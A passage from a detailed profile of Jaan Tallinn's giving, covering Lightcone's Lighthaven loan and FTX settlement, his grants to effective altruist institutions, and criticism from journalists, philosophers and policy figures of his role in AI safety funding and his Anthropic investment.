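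Still, the loan is probably cheap. Lightcone also owns a building next door worth about $1 million, and it expected a mortgage on that building to cost around $70,000 a year, or about 7%. It found that commercial lenders don't like lending to nonprofits. At 7%, the interest on $20 million would be $1.4 million a year, so by this rough comparison Tallinn's terms save Lightcone about $400,000 a year. They also made the purchase possible, since a bank would be very unlikely to lend the full price of a hotel, plus money for repairs, to a team that had mostly built websites.

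Lightcone couldn't easily make the payment due in November 2024, and negotiated a delay until March 2025. It eventually paid with the help of money that arrived from SFF and the EA Infrastructure Fund in the middle of that year. (A footnote in the 2025 appeal puts the delay a year earlier, but Lightcone described it in the 2024 appeal while the payment was still outstanding, so the footnote is probably a slip.)

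As a result, Lightcone paid two years' interest in 2025, or $2 million. That year SFF recommended that Tallinn give Lightcone $661,000, plus a matching pledge of up to $650,000. On balance, money went from Lightcone to Tallinn's company in 2025, although Tallinn also had $20 million tied up in the campus. Some of his grants to other organisations are spent on rent at Lighthaven. MATS Research, which trains AI safety researchers and was to receive $289,000 from him in 2025, provided about $1.2 million of the campus's revenue that year. It has since arranged to move its programme elsewhere.

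### A second debt, and what the lender can decide

Lightcone also owes Tallinn money because of FTX. When the FTX bankruptcy estate sought the return of FTX's grants to Lightcone, Tallinn and the Survival and Flourishing Corp, the company behind SFF's software, provided $1.7 million for the settlement. They treated most of it as an advance on future donations. Tallinn withholds half of any grant SFF recommends for Lightcone until the withheld money totals $1.29 million. Lightcone says this figure is lower than $1.7 million because Tallinn thought that was fairer.

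The 2025 figures in the table are therefore too high. Lightcone had applied for a matching rate of 25 cents on the dollar for up to $2.6 million in outside donations, which gives the $650,000 that SFF lists. Because half was held back, the rate was 12.5 cents and Lightcone could receive at most $325,000.

Unlike a bank, Tallinn could decide both whether to grant Lightcone the delay in 2024 and how much to donate to it. He also has a say in who evaluates its applications to SFF. Habryka told a reader of the 2024 appeal that missing the two upcoming interest payments would leave Lightcone close to bankruptcy, so refusing the delay could have ended Lightcone.

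But Tallinn would gain little by calling in the loan. He would own a hotel that Lightcone has rebuilt around small conversation nooks, and he would have damaged an organisation he has spent years funding. In the cases Lightcone describes, he gave it more time or asked for less money. Lightcone has not reported any conditions on what LessWrong publishes or whom Lighthaven hosts. He may have influence without them, though, because anyone running Lightcone would hesitate to seriously offend him.

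### Lightcone's other funders

Tallinn became so important to Lightcone partly because it lost other funders. In 2022 its main funders were the FTX Future Fund, Open Philanthropy and SFF. After FTX collapsed, Good Ventures, the foundation of Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, stopped accepting Open Philanthropy's recommendations to fund Lightcone. Lightcone says the foundation would no longer pay for "rationality community building", even as a small part of an organisation's work, and was worried about Moskovitz's reputation.

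Lightcone presents this loss as unrelated to the quality of its work. That is mostly right, but Eli Rose, who had evaluated Lightcone for Open Philanthropy, was more careful. Rose considered LessWrong strongly positive for AI safety, but said that Good Ventures had left before Open Philanthropy decided whether to keep funding Lightcone and how much to give. He also guessed that returns on extra money diminish faster for LessWrong than for many other grantees, since users write most of the site's content.

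Habryka estimated very roughly that Lightcone had kept only a sixth of its 2022 funding. He treated the three funders as equal, counted two as gone, and halved SFF's share to account for the settlement. Lightcone cut its spending from about $8 million a year to $3 million. Private donors helped it through 2023, especially McCaleb and Ethereum co-founder Vitalik Buterin, who gave $1 million each. Scott Alexander gave $100,000.

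Lightcone's late-2024 appeal asked for $3 million and raised just over $2 million. A year later, with less than a month's money in the bank, Lightcone said it needed $2 million to carry on as before. Habryka expected to close Lightcone and start selling Lighthaven if it raised less than $1.4 million. Its *Our 2026 Fundraiser* page on the donation site Every.org shows $1,457,155 raised, not counting gifts made elsewhere.

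In its 2026 round, SFF recommended $3,011,000 for Lightcone from Moskovitz, whose own foundation had ruled Lightcone out, but only $178,000 from Tallinn, plus a matching pledge of $493,000. Moskovitz's grant is the largest SFF has listed for Lightcone and would cover about a year and a half at the $2 million a year Lightcone said it needed. Tallinn is still Lightcone's lender, but for now he is no longer its main donor.

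### Effective altruist bodies

Tallinn's grants to effective altruism's own institutions are smaller and less regular. The Survival and Flourishing Fund lists $5.3 million in his name for the six institutions below, plus a matching pledge of $239,000.

More than half of this, $2,784,000, went to the Long-Term Future Fund in 2021 and 2023. The fund makes its own grants, so Tallinn was letting other grantmakers choose where the money went. Lightcone has never applied to the fund because Habryka is one of its managers. The EA Infrastructure Fund, which supports the movement's projects, received $699,000 in 2021 and later made the grant that helped Lightcone pay its overdue interest.

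Three teams at the Centre for Effective Altruism received $405,000 in the second half of 2023: $166,000 for the team that runs EA Global, $126,000 for the EA Forum team, and $113,000 for the team that handles problems such as misconduct in the community. SFF recommended another $117,000 for the centre in 2025 and $12,000 for its AI events in 2026. These are small sums for an organisation that works across the whole movement, and the centre doesn't depend on Tallinn the way Lightcone has.

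80,000 Hours has received $242,000 in his name, most of it from the Initiative Committee in 2024. Before that it received $440,000 from SFF's own account in 2019 and 2020.

The Centre for Enabling EA Learning & Research (CEEALAR), formerly the "EA Hotel", houses people in Blackpool, England, while they study or work on projects. It received $61,000 in 2021 and $224,000 in 2022, and SFF recommended $646,000 for it in 2026, along with the matching pledge. Surprisingly, that is more than three times Tallinn's outright grant to Lightcone in the same round. Wytham Abbey, a manor house near Oxford that the movement used for conferences, received only $76,000, in 2023.

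Here too, the charity that receives a gift is not always the one it is meant for. In 2021 the Centre for Effective Altruism received $1.9 million from Tallinn on behalf of the Alpenglow Group, now the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, which advises the British government on extreme risks.

### The communities' share of his giving

In 2021, the year CFAR received its largest grant, Tallinn gave nearly as much to the two communities' institutions as to AI safety research and policy. The table covers all the grants that SFF lists in his name for that year.

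| Purpose | Amount ($M) | Share |
|---|---|---|
| CFAR, LessWrong and Lightcone | 2.64 | 14% |
| Long-Term Future Fund, EA Infrastructure Fund and CEEALAR | 2.85 | 16% |
| AI safety research and policy | 6.01 | 33% |
| Everything else | 6.87 | 37% |
| Total | 18.37 | 100% |

The AI figure includes $1.22 million for the Center on Long-Term Risk, $1 million for David Krueger's group at Cambridge, $898,000 for Critch's research at Berkeley, $844,000 for the Centre for the Governance of AI, $542,000 for Ought and $485,000 for the AI Objectives Institute. Seven smaller grants make up the remaining $1.02 million. "Everything else" includes Alpenglow and research on feeding people after a global disaster.

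Some of these choices are debatable. The Long-Term Future Fund gives much of its money to people working on AI risk. If its $2.09 million counts as AI funding instead, the communities' share drops from 30% to 19% and AI's share rises to 44%.

By 2025, far more of Tallinn's grant money was intended for AI safety and policy than for community institutions. Of his $24.9 million in outright grants, $778,000, or 3%, was for Lightcone and the Centre for Effective Altruism. Roughly $15 million, or 60%, was for organisations that plainly work on AI safety or AI policy, such as the AI Policy Institute ($1,635,000) and the AI Futures Project ($1,535,000). Adding the matching pledges raises the communities' share only to 4%.

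Tallinn has committed more to the communities than his grants alone. His grants since 2019 to Lightcone, CFAR and the six effective altruist bodies total about $14.7 million, less than the $20 million he lent for a building complex in Berkeley.

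## How critics and observers describe his role

Most outsiders who write about Tallinn give him a sentence or two in a story about something else, but the business magazine Fortune gave him a whole article. Kahn (2020), in *He's worried A.I. may destroy humanity*, called him the technology investor who has "arguably done the most" about that danger, ahead of the much more famous Elon Musk. Kahn cited the two institutes Tallinn co-founded, in Cambridge and Massachusetts, and his gifts to MIRI and the Future of Humanity Institute, a research centre at Oxford. Kahn gave no totals for either man, so the ranking is a matter of judgement, but Tallinn had by then worked on the problem for more than a decade.

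Kahn was wrong to write that Tallinn's concern, like Musk's, started with an early investment in DeepMind. Tallinn met Yudkowsky in March 2009, and DeepMind wasn't founded until 2010. By his own account, he invested because he was already worried and wanted to talk to the staff about safety. Kahn presents him as an investor who became afraid after seeing a powerful technology up close, which leaves out the rationalist community and the roughly one thousand blog posts Tallinn had read.

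### After the OpenAI crisis

In November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, who returned within days. Many commentators blamed effective altruism, since some board members had ties to it. The news site Semafor called Tallinn one of the movement's most prominent backers and reported that he was now questioning the merits of running companies on its philosophy. He told Semafor that the crisis showed "the fragility of voluntary EA-motivated governance schemes", and that the world should not rely on them to work as intended.

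A reader who posted the story on the EA Forum thought it was poor journalism. The reader objected that Tallinn had said nothing against EA, only that these particular mechanisms weren't enough, and that few EAs working on AI safety had ever claimed they were. This seems right. Tallinn was criticising a way of controlling companies, which fits what he had told EA Global five years earlier about organisations that pursue two goals at once. He also kept funding the movement, and his grants for the second half of 2023 included the $405,000 for teams at the Centre for Effective Altruism.

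The same reader did object to another of Tallinn's remarks. Tallinn had told Semafor that he was still confused, but that participants in a prediction market now expected the affair to turn out badly for AI risk. The reader agreed with the conclusion but thought such a poll was unrepresentative and easy to game. If anything, Tallinn's use of a prediction market during a crisis is a sign of how much he has in common with the rationalists.

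### Lighthaven, FTX and Manifest

In June 2024 the Guardian published an article headlined "Sam Bankman-Fried funded a group with racist ties. FTX wants its $5m back". Bankman-Fried, the founder of FTX, had by then been tried and sentenced to prison for fraud. The group was Lightcone. The Guardian reported that FTX money had helped it buy Lighthaven, and that Manifest, a prediction market conference held there, had attracted speakers and guests with links to eugenics and scientific racism.

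The Guardian introduced Tallinn as the owner of Slimrock and correctly reported that Slimrock had lent Lightcone $20 million. Its description of him as a "Skype inventor and EA/rationalism adherent" was less precise, since he was one of several engineers who built Skype and doesn't call himself an effective altruist or a rationalist.

The financial allegations came from a lawsuit the FTX estate filed on 13 May 2024. PacerMonitor's *FTX Trading Ltd. et al v. Center for Applied Rationality et al* (2024), a copy of the court docket, lists CFAR, two Lightcone companies and the FTX Foundation as defendants, but not Tallinn. The estate's lawyers wrote that in July and August 2022 the foundation had sent two payments of $500,000 to a title company, a firm that holds deposits during property sales, to secure the Rose Garden Inn. They also alleged that Lightcone had spent a material part of its FTX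 grants on the hotel, but only "upon information and belief", a phrase lawyers use for something they suspect but can't yet show.

Habryka replied on the EA Forum that Lightcone had received about $4 million in grants from FTX and had spent nearly all of it before the collapse, mostly on an office space, LessWrong and a related forum for AI researchers. The other $1 million was the deposit, which he said had never belonged to Lightcone. FTX filed for bankruptcy a week after the sale closed, so when the title company tried to return the money, it couldn't reach anyone. The Vox journalist Kelsey Piper said that even a quick fact-check should have caught the claim that FTX money had bought the hotel.

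Piper and Habryka were right about who paid for the building, but FTX did put up the deposit that secured the deal until Tallinn's loan arrived. Lightcone Infrastructure also says FTX had encouraged it to expand aggressively. One forum commenter defended the Guardian's right to report what a serious law firm had alleged in court, but not how it presented the allegation. The headline stated the alleged funding as fact, and the article did not mention until about the fiftieth paragraph that Habryka had offered evidence against it.

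Lightcone left several of the estate's letters unanswered in 2023 because every lawyer Habryka interviewed advised him to wait. He later admitted this was "kind of a mistake". He also tried to raise money to pay the creditors back, but Open Philanthropy declined, and SFF's grant that year barely covered what Lightcone already owed. Before the lawsuit, Lightcone offered the estate between $700,000 and $900,000, which the estate turned down without a counter-offer.

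By the end of 2024 the two sides had settled for $1.7 million, about twice that offer and a third of the figure in the Guardian's headline. Tallinn helped fund the settlement, though he was not a party to the dispute. Lightcone spent another 15% of its FTX funding on legal fees.

On the EA Forum, much of the discussion was about the Guardian article's errors, and several people complained that no one was answering its charge about Manifest. One wrote that the article was bad but its central accusation was correct. Another did not want Richard Hanania, a writer Manifest had invited, anywhere near events that EA pays for. Defenders pointed out that Manifest was not an EA event and that anyone could buy a ticket. That is a fair answer about the 600 people who came, but not about the speakers, whom the organisers had chosen.

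Habryka answered that Lighthaven rents to almost anyone who pays enough, and that he didn't endorse all of its clients. He expected to host staff retreats for teams building more capable AI, though he said there was basically no group whose actions he condemned more. But Lightcone did more for Manifest than rent it a venue. Austin Chen, one of the organisers, wrote for Lightcone's 2024 appeal that Habryka had been "enthusiastically on board" and had walked an inexperienced team through the layout, catering and security. Habryka thought Manifest was great overall and said he would subsidise it.

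None of this connects Tallinn with the choice of speakers. He lent money to Lightcone, which rented its Lighthaven campus to the people who invited the speakers. Expecting a lender and donor of his importance to care whom the campus hosts would mean expecting him to use the loan to influence its programme, and the critics probably wouldn't be happier with one very rich man vetting speakers.

### Longtermism and climate change

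Other critics object to the ideas behind Tallinn's giving. One is Émile Torres, a philosopher who once belonged to this intellectual circle. Torres's *The Dangerous Ideas of "Longtermism" and "Existential Risk"* (Current Affairs, 2021) opens with Tallinn's 2020 comment to CNBC that climate change won't be an existential risk unless there is a runaway scenario, in which warming feeds on itself until Earth ends up like Venus. Torres saw this comment as a symptom of longtermism, the view that our effects on the very distant future matter more than almost anything else.

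Torres's argument is stronger than it may look. If the worst thing that can happen is the loss of humanity's whole future, a disaster that kills hundreds of millions of people but lets the survivors rebuild is minor by comparison. A rich person who reasons this way will spend money on speculative dangers and leave it to others to help the people already harmed by floods and droughts, who have no say in the decision. Torres concludes that longtermism gives elites a moral justification for what they wanted to do anyway.

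The philosopher Read writes in *Climate crisis and the dangers of tech-obsessed 'long-termism'* that Tallinn and Peter Thiel urge people to worry less about the climate. Read thinks ecological collapse may well be an existential threat. In *An odd and peculiar ideology*, an interview with Torres for the German site netzpolitik.org, Menhard introduces longtermism as Musk and Tallinn's central school of thought.

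Tallinn's remarks to CNBC don't fully support this criticism. He said that climate change probably won't end humanity, but left open the possibility that runaway warming could. That is different from telling people not to worry about climate change, and he has said himself that global warming matters.

Tallinn also doesn't need longtermism to justify his priorities. Since at least 2011 he has said that he has a serious chance of dying in an AI disaster. Anyone who believes that has reason enough to work on AI for the sake of people alive today. If he is wrong, Torres's complaint about priorities has more force, but the error is about AI, not about how much the distant future counts.

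### The "TESCREAL" critique

Torres later widened the argument with the computer scientist Timnit Gebru. They coined the acronym TESCREAL for a group of overlapping ideologies: transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. In *The TESCREAL Bundle*, a page from DAIR, the research institute Gebru founded, they trace much of the drive to build artificial general intelligence (AGI) to the same roots as Anglo-American eugenics. A summary by the Montreal AI Ethics Institute lists Tallinn among the current and former billionaires who subscribe to these ideologies or to their vision of the future. The others are Musk, Thiel, Altman, Moskovitz, Buterin, Bankman-Fried and the investor Marc Andreessen. According to the summary, they have together put tens of billions of dollars into the bundle, and this has motivated much of the research on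 AGI.

Some of the best evidence for the last claim comes from Lightcone, which boasted in its 2024 appeal that ideas from LessWrong had heavily influenced the leaders of at least four of the five biggest AI companies, and that DeepMind co-founder Shane Legg had been an early LessWrong poster. Habryka wrote in the same appeal that the wider community had probably done harm comparable in size to the good, and that he wasn't sure which was larger. Tallinn has funded that community for most of its existence, and he also invested in DeepMind and Anthropic. If warnings about AGI helped to start the race to build it, he was one of the main people involved.

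The list is much less convincing as an account of what he wants. The grants SFF recommended to him in 2026 include one for PauseAI Global, which opposes the development that the bundle is supposed to promote. The figure of tens of billions is the total for everyone on the list, whereas he gave $51 million in 2024. The link to eugenics is based on the history of the ideas, so it would apply equally to anyone who held them, whatever their view of eugenics.

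Critics often say that people in this circle neglect the harm AI does now, but Tallinn is a partial exception. Kahn's article was mainly about Tallinn's gifts of 350 ether in January 2018 and 50 bitcoins in March 2020 to Faculty AI, a London company. The gifts were worth about $750,000 in total at the time and paid for research on making AI fair, private, robust and explainable. But Tallinn told Kahn that the research appealed to him partly because the same techniques might make it safer to deploy something smarter than us. Faculty was also an odd recipient of charity, since Tallinn's investment company owned almost 9% of it and it was already winning government contracts.

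### Money in AI policy

In November 2025 David Sacks, an investor who advises President Trump on AI, made nearly the opposite accusation, writing on X that public distrust of AI had been manufactured (Fortune, 2025). He cited the work of Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a researcher on tech culture who has documented hundreds of groups that favour strict regulation of advanced AI or a moratorium on it. She traces much of their money to a small circle of EA donors and names Moskovitz, Tallinn, Buterin and Bankman-Fried.

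Weiss-Blatt is right about Tallinn. Most of the money in his outright SFF grants for 2025 went to AI safety and policy. In April 2025, one recipient, the AI Futures Project, published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI advances very fast. Tallinn was also funding Lightcone, which built the scenario's website. *AI 2027* is one of the most widely read warnings about AI, with more than nine million views by Lightcone's count. SFF publishes its grants to both organizations, but Tallinn has said that about half of his giving doesn't appear on SFF's list.

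Weiss-Blatt's research shows who funds the groups, but it doesn't establish Sacks's conclusion that they created the distrust. That would take evidence that people worry about AI because of these groups, and people have plenty of other reasons to worry, starting with their jobs. Sacks is also defending a policy that the groups oppose.

Gebru and Torres think this circle of donors is driving the race to AGI, while Sacks thinks it is holding AI back. Both sides can cite things Tallinn has done. Hsu introduces him to podcast listeners as someone who uses his wealth against the risks of AGI "while making early foundational investments" in the companies developing it.

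### The argument over Anthropic

People inside the two communities have pressed him hardest on that combination. The LessWrong critic who got him to agree that investing signals approval had a larger complaint. Tallinn and Moskovitz both invested in Anthropic's first funding round. The critic argued that the company would have had a harder time starting up without them, and might have lost many of its early backers if the wider community had also refused its support. The critic acknowledged that this would have alienated the founders and given up the community's influence over them as well as any profits, but still thought it would have been better to coordinate against yet another company trying to build AGI.

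Tallinn described his policy as, roughly, to invest in AI and spend the proceeds on AI safety, and said he was open to improving it. He gave three reasons for it. First, prominent AI founders can easily raise money, so Anthropic would have found ordinary venture capital without him, perhaps on better terms. He thought the founders had wanted investors like him because they didn't want the profit motive to shape their early strategy. Second, he gives more when he is richer. Third, his giving is needed more if AI progresses faster.

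The last two points together act as a kind of insurance. His shares rise sharply if AI advances quickly, which is when safety work most needs money. If AI advances slowly, the shares do poorly and he has less to give, but the need is also less urgent. The critic accepted this part of the argument and agreed that Anthropic could probably have raised a few hundred million dollars elsewhere.

Tallinn's wealth is useful as insurance only if he can spend it in time, though. When asked why SFF's grants weren't larger given how rich he is, he cited cryptocurrency prices and liquidity, meaning how much of his wealth he could readily turn into cash. In a very fast AI takeoff, he might therefore be extremely rich on paper but unable to do much about the takeoff.

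The argument about replacement has a gap too, because other investors could have supplied the same money but not the endorsement of someone known for worrying about extinction. Tallinn conceded that having "aligned" investors may have helped Anthropic recruit its first staff, though he wasn't sure. For a new AI company, the first researchers may matter more than the first investment. His uncertainty is a bigger problem for his defence than he made it sound, because he can't say how much he sped the company up.

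Tallinn didn't claim to know whether the investment did more good than harm. He wrote that "sign uncertainty sucks", meaning that it is miserable not to know whether an action helps or hurts, and that SFF's recommenders keep coming back to the same problem. As a modest remedy, the critic proposed that Tallinn publish his concerns about a company before investing in it, so that engineers thinking of working there would know what to watch for. Tallinn replied that outside AI he could hardly remember having such concerns about a startup, which didn't address AI companies, the only ones the proposal was really about.

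The critic also wanted him to fund tougher opposition. Tallinn's published priorities included liability laws, labels for AI products, committees with a veto over AI development, and a global off-switch. The critic thought companies would get around most of these, and suggested paying organisers to help local residents block new data centres. The 2026 recommendation for PauseAI Global is at least a step in this direction, although SFF's recommenders had a large part in it.

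### Thanks from grantees

Comments on Tallinn's yearly LessWrong reports are friendlier. On the 2024 report, one reader thanked him for funding a huge portion, perhaps a majority, of the "quality-adjusted attempts to avert doom". Another commenter credited him with helping to launch the AI Futures Project and *AI 2027*. Lightcone calls SFF "a great funder to us" in its 2024 appeal.

Organisations that hope for another grant have good reason to be polite in public, and people who dislike how he spends his money are less likely to comment on a post about it. The thanks for *AI 2027* are still useful evidence, because they concern a specific project and SFF's records show that he supported it. The "majority" is harder to believe, because Moskovitz is a much larger donor. By no means all of Moskovitz's money is for AI, but Tallinn could only have had more impact if one thinks his grants were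 much better chosen.
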